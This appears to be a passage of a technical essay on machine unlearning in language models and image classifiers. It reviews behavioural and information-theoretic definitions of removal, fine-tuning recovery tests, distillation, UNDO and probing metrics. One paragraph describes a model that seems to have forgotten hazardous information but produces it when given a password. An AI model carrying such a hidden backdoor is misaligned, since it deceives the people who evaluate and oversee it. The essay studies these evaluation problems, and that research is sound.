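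Because the definition asks whether suitable conditions exist, denying a capability means ruling out all of them, just as with the maximum. Unlike the maximum, it also gives a reason to set refusals and gibberish aside before scoring. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions the models answered, and by this measure their results look quite different. The Llama model that scored 3% was right on 59% of the questions it answered, so it answered only about 5% of all the questions (3% divided by 59%). In Hindi it answered about 77% and got 49% of those right. Its total score rose more than tenfold because it answered far more often, although its accuracy on the questions it answered fell somewhat.

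A second Llama model, edited with a different method, shows why it matters to separate how often a model answers from how often its answers are right. Worked examples raised its score on the same questions from 11% to 21%, mostly because it answered more of them. Its accuracy when it answered was 30% both times, not far above guessing, so the higher score is little evidence that knowledge had returned.

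Setting non-answers aside could overstate the first model's ability if the 5% of questions it answered were unusually easy. Harding and Sharadin accept that the evidence is weaker when a model rarely tries, and suggest evaluators may then need to look at its internal states.

Perfect suppression is a harder case for them. A model might never attempt the task under any prompt, although it would succeed if it did. Their basic definition seems to imply that this model keeps the capability, but they think most people would want to say that training had removed it. They offer an amendment that requires the attempt to be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has some reasonable probability of making it. The amendment gives the intuitive answer when people can only prompt the model. It works less well when somebody can change the weights, because a little training may make the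 attempt available again.

Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned network as a new model, so its success at a task doesn't directly show that the original network could do it. They accept that success as indirect evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computation. This seems right for a behavioural test, but it means that capability is no longer a yes-or-no matter, because the answer depends on how much training the test allows.

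### What ignorance should look like

Defining removal as failure requires deciding what the edited model should output instead of the correct answer. On a four-option test, a model that always refuses or always picks a wrong option scores 0%, while a model that guesses scores about 25%. A retrained model may score higher, because general knowledge sometimes rules out an option or two.

Consistent error is the worst of these, even though it produces the lowest possible score. Ben gave Carla a full bit of information by always misreporting the coin, and a model that always avoids the right answer also reveals information about it. On a four-option question, one wrong answer cuts the uncertainty from 2 bits to about 1.58, the base-2 logarithm of the three options left. If the model varies its wrong answers, a user can ask repeatedly and see which option never comes up.

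Doshi and Stickland kept training and adjusting their models until accuracy on the unlearned subject fell below 20%. A model that had lost the knowledge and was guessing would usually have scored higher than that. The threshold therefore favoured models that stopped answering, which makes it less surprising that so much knowledge came back when the questions changed.

If a model refuses regardless of which option is right, its refusals give no information about the answer, but they show that somebody has singled out the subject. Chance performance is a sensible target for an ability the model shouldn't have at all, but open-ended questions have no obvious chance level.

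The remaining candidate is the retrained model's answer, but benchmarks don't apply it consistently. Yoon, Jun and No note that MUSE, which tests the removal of news articles and books, uses a retrained model to judge privacy leakage. For memorised text, it instead measures overlap with the original wording and treats less overlap as better.

One MUSE question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669. The retrained model, which had not trained on the article, produced a string of irrelevant codes under greedy decoding. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 64 samples from it, the most revealing one gave the answer 669. This was presumably a lucky guess, and a fairly easy one. Under a rule that allowed no correct answers in 64 samples, the model would fail even though it had never trained on the article.

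### A near-perfect match that relearned quickly

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) deliberately set up a case in which an edited model gave the same answers as the retrained model on every test, and found that the capability could still be easy to recover.

The experiments used two kinds of small language model. One had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the capability to remove, so the retrained model had the same design but was trained only on the English. The other had 300 million parameters and was trained on arithmetic mixed with English text. The training data for its retrained counterpart included addition and subtraction but no multiplication or division.

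Lee and colleagues then trained each original model to copy its retrained counterpart. They did this by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. The student had to match the probability of every possible next token, which is much more demanding than matching the teacher's favourite answer. The measure of mismatch was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

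where P(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, Q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The training text included Korean, or multiplication and division, so the student also learned to copy the teacher's ignorance. The divergence fell almost to zero.

As a control, they trained a student from random weights in the same way, and it also came to match the teacher almost perfectly. The retrained model, the edited original and this new student now all had nearly the same outputs.

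Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on the forgotten material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic text. They repeated this at ten learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and checked progress every five steps. They plotted the best result an attacker could have achieved by each point. In both settings, the edited original recovered the forgotten capability much faster than the other two, and the gap appeared early. The random-start student's curve stayed close to the retrained model's. The same pattern held at every learning rate.

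The networks' outputs on the kind of text Lee and colleagues used for matching can't explain this difference. The two students had the same design and teacher but started from different weights. Something in the original's weights survived the training and made Korean easier to relearn. It may not all have been knowledge of Korean, because the original had also trained on twice as much text as the retrained model, and some general benefit of that could have survived. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that matching a retrained model's behaviour is enough to remove a capability.

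Lee and colleagues first suppressed the capability with an ordinary unlearning technique, then distilled the suppressed model into a network with random weights. The new network generally relearned the capability much more slowly than the suppressed one, and in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model. It had been trained only on the suppressed model's outputs, so it could not acquire anything in that model's weights that never affected those outputs.

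Distillation still depends on the quality of the teacher's outputs. One unlearning technique left the arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and about 7% on multiplication and division. Distilling that model gave weaker protection than distilling one left with 80% and about 1% by another technique. Some techniques also make the teacher's outputs very unnatural. The original language model typically gave the correct next Korean token a probability of about one in 32. A technique that trains towards uniform guessing reduced this to about one in 240,000, and one that trains directly against the forget set reduced it to below one in a quadrillion, far lower than a model that didn't know Korean would give.

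Starting from random weights costs about as much as the original training. The cheaper version, called UNDO, only partly damages the suppressed network before repairing it:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

Here θ is the weights, N is random noise, α is how much of the old network to replace, and β is the size of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network is completely random. The damaged copy then trains with the suppressed model as its teacher until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained task, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

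More damage made the capability harder to relearn, but repairing the model then took more computation. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly linearly with that computation, while arithmetic needed α of at least 0.55 for a substantial gain. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining data for Korean and 20% for arithmetic. Models treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, and producing them took 60–80% as much computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering before retraining requires labelling all of it.

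These figures come from very small models, and the results were less impressive on a larger one. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, and tested it with WMDP. The model became harder to reteach, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%. With α at 0.6, MMLU accuracy dropped to 25%, the level of guessing. Overall, the balance between forgetting and usefulness was similar to that of rival methods. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. That is plausible, but checking it would take far more computing power.

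### When outputs are enough

These objections to a behavioural definition don't apply where users have access only to outputs. If two networks give the same outputs with the same probabilities for every input, someone who can only ask questions can't exploit any difference in their weights. Limiting the model's behaviour is therefore enough to address a complaint like Schrems's. The developer can also include filters in the system being tested. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability but lacks the ability in that deployment.

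The claim still needs a stated class of procedures, which should include questioning by people who use their knowledge of how the developer edited the model to choose their questions. A limit estimated from ordinary customers' prompts won't cover such questioning.

A claim that a model fails the task also needs to specify the model version, because the model may no longer fail after the developer's next update. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their edited models on ordinary web text, without trying to reteach biology. The Llama model that had dropped to 12% on biology questions rose to 71%, slightly above its original score. In most cases, 100 training steps restored performance completely. A developer could restore the capability by accident, and so could a customer who fine-tunes the model through a paid online service without seeing the weights.

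## Information about the answer left in the weights

Two networks can give the same answers even though one has kept far more from its training, as the Korean experiment showed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore define the removal of a fact by what the edited weights contain. Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, the training documents had reflected this, and the developer had trained and edited the model in the same way. If the edit removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. Training is partly random, so the weights will differ anyway, but nobody should be able to work out from them which year is correct.

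In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights of the original model and U the removal procedure. U fully removes the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

which means that the edited weights hold zero bits of mutual information about the answer. Deeb and Roger restrict this to questions that people can't practically guess. General knowledge rules out a founding date a million years ago, but it is little help in choosing between 1948 and 1949.

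A retrained model can fail this test because it may learn the year from pages the developer kept, and an edited model can pass it even if its weights are quite unlike those of any retrained model. The definition also differs from what a person may want when they ask a developer to delete their records. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) uses mutual information for that case too, but measures how much an output reveals about whether it reflects the retained data alone or a mixture that includes the deleted records.

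A model that consistently avoids the right answer also fails Deeb and Roger's definition, because which answer it avoids depends on which answer is right. Kaleem's suppressed models gave people's true cities unnaturally low probabilities, so by this definition the models had not lost those facts, even if no other trace of the facts remained.

### One model, two possible worlds

Mutual information is defined for random variables, and the founding year of the WHO is not random. If 1948 is the only possible answer, its entropy H(Y) is zero, so every model has zero information about it. Even a model that was never edited would then meet the definition.

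To get a useful quantity, an evaluator has to imagine that a coin toss decided whether the documents give the year as 1948 or 1949. The developer trains and edits a model in each case, and the mutual information measures how much the edited weights reveal about which year the documents gave. It is a property of the whole imagined experiment, so nobody can calculate it from a single file of weights. It also depends on the probabilities the evaluator chooses. If 1948 has a probability of 0.9, there are only about 0.47 bits to remove, compared with one bit for a fair coin. The evaluator must also decide what else would change with the year, such as the dates of anniversary celebrations.

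Other researchers have run into the same problem. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) has to assume an "analysis distribution over datasets" before it can measure the information that a trained model holds about its data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) begin with mutual information, but because they have only one dataset and one trained model, in practice they measure how much shorter a description of the data becomes when the model is available. When they train on random strings, however, they know the process that produced the data, so they can calculate the data's information content exactly.

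Deeb and Roger ask an edited model many unrelated questions and use its accuracy as a rough guide to the information left in its weights. Testing many different facts takes the place of training models in several worlds where the answer to a single question varies.

### What zero information guarantees

Write W for the edited weights. If the mutual information is zero, W and Y are independent:

Pr(Y = y | W = w) = Pr(Y = y)

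Suppose somebody uses the weights, some unrelated knowledge K and any amount of computing power to produce a guess G. If W and K together are independent of Y, then G is too, because it depends on nothing else except chance. The probability that the guess is right is therefore

Pr(G = Y) = Σ Pr(G = y) Pr(Y = y) ≤ max Pr(Y = y)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is a weighted average of their probabilities, and an average can't exceed its largest member. For the fair choice between 1948 and 1949 the limit is one half. This covers prompting, reading activations, fine-tuning and any technique that people invent later, so the evaluator doesn't need to list a class of elicitation procedures.

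The knowledge and the weights, taken together, must be independent of the answer. Suppose one coin toss determines the year, with heads meaning 1948. Ben tosses a second coin as a password, and the weights record only whether the two coins match. Neither the weights nor Ben's coin alone gives any information about the year, but anyone who has both can work it out.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose a procedure that uses the weights picks the right year 80% of the time. Once we know its guess, the only remaining uncertainty about the year is whether the guess is right, which is at most H(0.8), or about 0.72 bits. So

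I(W; Y) ≥ I(G; Y) ≥ 1 − H(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits

The first inequality holds because a guess can't contain more information about the year than the weights it came from, just as Dan couldn't learn more from Carla than Ben had told her. The figure is a lower limit on the information in the weights, because a better procedure might get the year right every time.

When a question has more than two possible answers, there is more information to remove. Identifying a day of the year takes about 8.5 bits if all 365 are equally likely, and knowing the star sign provides about 3.6 of them. The model that refused to give the judge's birthday but answered "Pisces" had kept at least 3.6 bits of information about the date.

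A failed attempt to recover the answer does not show whether the weights still contain it. At 50% accuracy, the formula gives a lower limit of zero bits, which is true of every model. The weights might hold the answer in an encrypted form that no practical attack can read. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) describes such a model, which seems to have forgotten hazardous information but produces it when the prompt contains a password. Roger thinks fine-tuning is a useful test because making a model resist fine-tuning by a well-equipped attacker is hopeless. If someone did make a model that resistant, it could pass the test with all of the information still in its weights.

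### Training on some facts to recover others

Fine-tuning the edited model on the forgotten facts could teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by randomly splitting a set of independent facts into two groups, T and V. The developer removes both. The tester then trains the edited model on T and asks it about V. If the facts are independent, training on T can't teach the model anything about V, so any answers about V that come back must have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger call this Retraining on T, although it is fine-tuning and doesn't involve a retrained model in the sense used so far.

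Fine-tuning a model on some of the forgotten facts can also bring back others. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) hypothesises that unlearning methods add a single inhibiting mechanism that covers all the forgotten facts, so fine-tuning that disables it for some of them disables it for the rest.

The 2024 experiments used four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- Years: major events of the twentieth century and when they happened, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975.
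- MMLU: the test of academic knowledge, grouped into categories that share little information.
- WMDP-Deduped: 785 of the 3,260 biology and cyber questions in WMDP, without near-duplicates or questions that test a skill.
- Random Birthdays: invented names with random years of birth, which the researchers first taught to the model by fine-tuning.

Each split had 157 questions. Four splits (628 questions) formed T, and one formed V. The main model was Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters). Deeb and Roger tried three removal methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set while training it normally on the retain set. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disturbs the activations that harmful text produces and preserves the others. Random incorrect answer trains the model on sentences that state each of the wrong options. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences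 to remove the facts but multiple-choice questions for the recovery and the test, since forgetting should not depend on the format. For the main results, they considered only edits that reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5%.

They measured the outcome with a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the edited model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

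The original model goes through the same training because practice with the question format can raise its score too. For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The methods had hidden most of the information without removing it from the weights.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 57%. A model that guessed at random would score about 25% on four-option questions, which is a recovery rate of 38%. Counting only accuracy above guessing, the recovery rate falls from 88% to about 80%, which is still a very poor result for methods meant to remove information.

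Deeb and Roger also applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%. Training on T still brought accuracy on the Years questions back to a high level, so the need to protect the model's other abilities doesn't explain the recovery. In another experiment, they taught a model the birthdays with its upper layers frozen, then froze the lower layers and trained the upper ones to hide only some people's birthdays. They meant this to be a hard case, since the model still had to answer for everyone else. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from about 98% to 35%, and training on T quickly raised it to 83%.

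### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

For birthdays that the model had learned by ordinary fine-tuning, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Models score close to 100% on these birthdays before the edit, so those rates correspond to an accuracy of about 35% at most, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse, and warn that benchmarks built on inserted facts may make removal methods look more effective than they are.

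This contrast is the least secure of the 2024 findings. In an earlier version of the experiment, the list of birthdays accidentally included some names more than once with different dates, and the "removed" birthdays did come back. Deeb and Roger fixed the list after a reviewer's question, and the result reversed for two of the three methods. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, then ran the test on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found that accuracy on Random Birthdays returned to between 74% and 89% for five older methods. On a second model, Zephyr, accuracy for four of them ended between 46% and 56%. Several of these edits had barely worked to begin with, but accuracy after gradient ascent, which trains directly against the forgotten answers, went from 24% back to 87% on Llama. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuned facts are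 generally easy to remove.

The narrower claim that fine-tuned facts are easier to suppress has better support. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones added by fine-tuning, in two models that take both images and text. Under identical settings, accuracy on the invented ones dropped sharply within one pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. This comparison didn't test whether the facts could be recovered, so it doesn't settle how much information stayed in the weights.

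They also point out that a developer can undo fine-tuning without damaging other knowledge by restoring the earlier weights. In Deeb and Roger's terms, those weights hold exactly zero bits about a randomly chosen birthday, because the developer produced them before anyone drew the date. Developers usually have no copy of the weights from before a model learned a particular fact in pretraining, and Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, removing pretraining knowledge must damage some other knowledge.

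### What newer methods changed

Later work supports the finding that older methods mostly hide pretrained knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports fine-tuning edited models on as little as a tenth of the forget set and testing them on the rest. In the worst case, accuracy rose from 0% to over 60%. But the 2024 result covered only particular methods, and newer ones do much better on the same test. Guo and colleagues train blocks of layers from an edited model inside the original model, so that the rest of the edited network can't mask what those blocks still contain. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, steer the edit away from activation patterns that many texts share, because fine-tuning restores those most easily.

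| Test | Facts | Method | Original model | After the edit | After training on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | WMDP-Deduped | RMU | 65.6% | 29.9% | 64.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | WMDP-Deduped | their own | 65.6% | 29.2% | 38.8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Years | RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Years | their best | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues | WMDP biology | RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
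| Xiao and colleagues | WMDP biology | their best | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The methods in each pair look almost equally good before the recovery attempt. Measuring the remaining information in bits makes the difference between them clearer. For a question with four equally likely answers, the earlier argument gives a lower limit of 2 − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 3 bits, where a is the accuracy after the attempt. On the Years questions, RMU's accuracy of 64.3% implies that at least about 0.49 bits per question remained, while the best method's 30.9% implies only about 0.01. That model may still hold more information than this attack reveals.

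Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute the 2024 result partly to the amount of damage Deeb and Roger accepted. In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang marked when the model's error on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning could generally undo what the model had forgotten after that point, but not what it had forgotten before. They explain this by saying that a crude edit breaks general concepts that the forgotten facts rely on, and that training on an attacker's data, which contains the same concepts, repairs them. This fits the 2024 experiments, where even very destructive edits didn't help.

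In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested a later method from the same group on three models and five kinds of material, leaving out benchmarks with inserted facts because of Deeb and Roger's warning. After the attack, the probability of the forgotten answers was still lower than in the original model, and the reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best older method, partly because the older methods achieved so little. For one harmful tendency, condoning cruelty to animals, the probability of each token fell by only about 13%, although such reductions compound over a long answer. An attacker who knew how the method worked did no better than one who just fine-tuned the model, but Sondej and colleagues tried this on only two models and two kinds of material.

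### Independent facts that nobody can guess

A high score on V proves that information remained only if training on T doesn't teach the model about V. Deeb and Roger checked this for the birthdays by training a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. They could not run the same check on the other three sets, because Llama had learned those facts in pretraining.

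Facts that look unrelated can still fail to be independent. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, into multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5 on some of them. The model's accuracy improved significantly on held-out questions about other invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it can't have been recalling those answers and must have learned regularities in how the answers were written.

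*PrivUn* (2026) measured this kind of effect for personal details, using a retrained model for comparison. After fine-tuning on some of the details, the retrained model produced about 13% of the held-out ones, so the details were not fully independent of each other. After the same number of passes, a model edited with a common unlearning method produced 58%, close to the original model's 61%. Most of the held-out details that the edited model produced must therefore still have been in its weights.

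The other assumption is that the answers can't be guessed from general knowledge, but some WMDP answers plainly can. One question asks what a software testing tool's "max_len" setting does, and the right option is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. Of the 28 cyber questions Sondej and Yang looked at, the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 where the attack raised accuracy and 14% of the other 7. These groups are so small that the difference is only weak evidence. But if questions do contain such clues, the fair baseline is the score a good guesser would get without access to the edited weights, and that score may be well above 25%.

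Fine-tuning can also bring back a model's ability to guess. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes an edit to Zephyr that broke the whole model. Fine-tuning then raised its accuracy on the forgotten subject by about 17 percentage points, while its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had partly repaired the broken model and had not restored the targeted knowledge.

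Low scores may be misleading for other reasons. Feng and colleagues found that the same fine-tuned models could seem to recover their knowledge of biology when choosing a letter from A to D, but not when the test compared the probabilities of the full answers. If the recovery on the letter test isn't due to guessing or new learning, it shows that information remained, even if the other test missed it. Deeb and Roger add that their test could miss facts if a method had hidden each one in a different part of the network, because restoring one would not restore the others.

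They also see no easy way to apply the test to an ability such as coding. Practice on some programs makes a model better at writing others, so T and V can't be independent. A developer who promises that a model can't help make a chemical weapon could use the test to check a list of separate facts about toxic molecules, but not the skill of combining those facts.

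## What probes can and cannot show about activations

Deeb and Roger looked for forgotten facts by training the edited model further. An evaluator can instead leave the weights unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations.

Suppose a developer has edited a model to forget the birth months of 200 people. An evaluator asks the model for the birth months of these 200 people and about 800 others, and records the activations at one layer for each question. Without changing the model, the evaluator trains a probe on the 800 to predict the month from the activations, and tests it on the 200. Guessing would give the right month about one time in twelve, so if the probe is right half the time, the activations contain information about the months, even if the model refuses every question.

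Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, express this evidence in bits. If T is the property, R the activations and q the probe, then

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where H_q(T | R) is the average of −log₂ q, with q the probability that the probe gives to the right answer. The formula gives only a lower limit, because a better probe might extract more. Twelve equally likely months have an entropy of about 3.58 bits. If the probe's average is 2 bits, the activations hold at least 1.58 bits about the month.

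### An edit that took six seconds

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, show how much an evaluator can miss by looking only at outputs. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and then tried to remove one class. They treat the network as two parts. The encoder, everything except the last layer, turns a photograph into a list of features. The head, the last layer, turns those features into a score for each class.

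Head distillation freezes the encoder and trains the head to copy the original model's outputs, with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity. This makes the target probability for that class zero and divides the total probability among the other nine classes.

The edit took 6.2 seconds, while retraining took just over two and a half hours. The edited model got every photograph of the forgotten class wrong. Under a membership inference attack, it resembled the retrained model more closely than models produced by five published methods did, and it ranked second when output probabilities were compared. But the edit left the encoder unchanged, so every activation before the last layer was the same as before.

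Jeon and colleagues then checked whether published methods had the same weakness. They froze each edited model's encoder and gave it a new head with random weights, which was in effect a probe. They trained the head on a random 2% of the training data, or 1,000 photographs, of which about 100 would show the forgotten class. The new head recognised over 82% of new photographs of that class on the encoders of several edited models, compared with at most 41% on the retrained model's encoder.

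The retrained encoder's 41% is about four times what guessing would achieve, although that encoder had never seen the class. Features that distinguish the other nine classes presumably help identify the tenth as well. Without a retrained model for comparison, an evaluator could easily have read 41% as a sign of failed removal.

### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues turn this comparison into a single number. Let Y be 1 if a photograph belongs to the forgotten class and 0 if it doesn't, and let Z_ℓ be the activations at layer ℓ. The letters u, r and o stand for the edited, retrained and original models. The Information Difference Index is

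IDI = Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓᵘ; Y) − I(Z_ℓʳ; Y)] / Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓᵒ; Y) − I(Z_ℓʳ; Y)]

The numerator of the index is how much more information about the forgotten class the edited model's activations contain than the retrained model's do. The denominator is the same excess for the original model. Suppose the information, summed over the layers, is 0.8 bits for the original model, 0.5 for the retrained model and 0.65 for the edited one. The index is then (0.65 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.5, so the edit has removed half of the excess.

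An index of 0 means that the edited model's activations contain as much information about the class as those of a model retrained without it, and an index of 1 means that they contain as much as the original model's. Head distillation scores exactly 1 because it doesn't change the encoder. A negative index means that the edited model's activations contain less information about the class than the retrained model's. Jeon and colleagues call this over-unlearning.

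Mutual information is hard to calculate for long lists of activations, so they estimate it with a method called InfoNCE. It trains two functions. One, f, turns a photograph's activations into a shorter list of numbers, and the other, g, assigns such a list to each of the two labels. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how well a photograph and a label match. For a batch of K photographs, training then tries to maximise

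(1/K) Σ_k log { exp[f(z_k) · g(y_k)] / ((1/K) Σ_j exp[f(z_k) · g(y_j)]) }

Each term compares a photograph's score for its own label with its average score for all the labels in the batch. If f gives every photograph the same scores, the two are equal on average and the total is no more than zero. If one photograph in ten belongs to the forgotten class and f separates that class perfectly from the rest, the total reaches about 0.47 bits, the full entropy of the label.

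These are some of the scores on CIFAR-10. Every model in the table got at least 99.9% of the forgotten photographs wrong.

| Method | What it does | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-T | Trains the model to copy a good teacher and a bad one | 1.014 |
| SALUN | Trains selected weights, using random labels | 0.936 |
| Random labelling | Trains on forgotten photographs with random labels | 0.830 |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on the retained photographs only | 0.671 |
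| EU-5 | Retrains the last five layers without the forgotten class | 0.528 |
| Gradient ascent | Trains against the forgotten photographs | 0.334 |
| COLA | Packs each retained class into a tight cluster, then trains the whole network | 0.010 |
| EU-10 | Retrains the last ten layers without the forgotten class | −0.349 |

COLA is Jeon and colleagues' own method. The index also indicated incomplete removal in a model that had passed a membership inference attack. The method used on this model fine-tuned only the last five layers to remove five ImageNet classes. The attack classified 10.2% of the forgotten photographs as training data, close to the 9.4% for the retrained model, but the index was 0.70.

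A low index can mean that the edit damaged the whole network. On ImageNet, EU-10 scored −0.05, but its accuracy on retained photographs was 72%, against 89% for the retrained model. Jeon and colleagues therefore warn against using the index alone. Adding up the layers is also a problem, because a shortfall in one layer can cancel an excess in another. For ResNet-18, Jeon and colleagues counted only the last two blocks of layers, since the original and retrained models hardly differ in the earlier ones.

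### Information that was in the input all along

Any network that preserves a photograph of a ship also preserves the information that the photograph shows a ship. Pimentel and colleagues raised this problem for probes in general, and it also affects the index. By contrast, the question "When was the World Health Organization founded?" doesn't contain its answer.

They worked with BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. Researchers had trained probes to predict parts of speech from these numbers, and took high accuracy as evidence that BERT had learned grammar. But BERT computes the numbers from the sentence, and processing can't add information. If no two sentences ever produce the same activations, processing doesn't lose any either, because somebody could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence. With S for the sentence and T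 for the part of speech,

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

The assumption of unique activations is mild if one ignores rounding, because there are far more lists of real numbers than sentences. Pimentel and colleagues note that even lists drawn at random would almost certainly all differ. The argument therefore doesn't depend on what BERT has learned, and it also applies to a network with random weights, as long as its layers are invertible. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts only about the language, not about the network.

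If a network's layers are invertible, the mutual information between its activations and any property of the input stays at its maximum, regardless of what the network has learned or forgotten. A retrained model would therefore fail a test for removal that required this information to be zero.

### Counting only what a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, avoid this problem by asking what a reader with limited computing power could do with the data. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with infinite computing power could decrypt them, but a realistic reader learns nothing from them.

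Let 𝓥 be a stated class of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains for this class is the lowest average penalty that any of its members can achieve:

H_𝓥(Y | X) = min over f in 𝓥 of the average of −log f[X](Y)

H_𝓥(Y) is the same quantity when the predictor doesn't see X. The 𝓥-information is the difference:

I_𝓥(X → Y) = H_𝓥(Y) − H_𝓥(Y | X)

If 𝓥 contains every possible predictor, 𝓥-information equals ordinary mutual information. For a smaller class, it measures only the information that predictors in that class can use. It is never negative, because predictors may always ignore X.

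Unlike mutual information, 𝓥-information can increase when data is processed. Suppose Ben writes his 90% accurate report of the coin toss in Finnish, which Dan can't read. The report gives Dan 0 bits of usable information. If Carla translates it, it gives him 0.53 bits, although she has added nothing about the coin. Similarly, a linear classifier can hardly recognise a ship from pixels, but a neural network can turn those pixels into features from which the classifier can recognise it.

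*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) also limits the data a probe learns from. It measures how much information a learner with given prior beliefs can extract from activations after seeing a certain number of labelled examples. With no examples, the paper's probes extract zero bits, and with unlimited examples the measure approaches 𝓥-information under suitable conditions. In between, it can be negative. When labelled data was very scarce, BERT's long activation vectors made the probes' predictions worse than they would have been without them. Jeon and colleagues' new heads, trained on 1,000 photographs, give one point on a similar curve of extracted information against number of examples. Description-length probing, a related method, adds up the probe's prediction losses along the whole curve.

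The Information Difference Index is better understood as a comparison of 𝓥-information than of mutual information. A photograph determines whether it shows the forgotten class, so if every photograph produces different activations, the activations of the original, retrained and edited models all carry the full 0.47 bits of mutual information, and the index is zero divided by zero. Jeon and colleagues get different estimates for different models because the function f, limited by its design and training, can't extract all the information in the activations.

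The limit also changes from layer to layer. For each layer, Jeon and colleagues build f by copying the design of the network's remaining layers and training the copy from random weights. At an early layer f is a deep network, but after the last layer of the encoder it is only a linear step. They find that the estimated information falls towards the end of the network, which they connect with a theory that networks discard irrelevant information as they process an input, but part of the fall could come from f having fewer layers.

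Comparisons between models are safer, because f has the same design for every model at a given layer. The index measures how much easier it is to pick out the forgotten class from the edited model's activations than from the retrained model's. An index of 0 means that, for one kind of probe, the class is no easier to pick out overall from the edited model. Jeon and colleagues go too far when they describe this as complete removal of all information about the forget set.

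### Probes that learn the task and probes that miss the answer

An accurate probe may have found grammar in the activations, or it may have just learned the task during its own training. To distinguish the two, Hewitt and Liang (discussed by Pimentel and colleagues) proposed a control in which every word gets a random label. A probe that learns the random labels too is good at memorising, so they preferred probes that did well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

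Pimentel and colleagues reject this choice. They argue that if the aim is to measure how much information is present, the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, however it achieves that accuracy. This is right for their question, but someone checking a removal usually wants to know what the network contributes, which requires a comparison.

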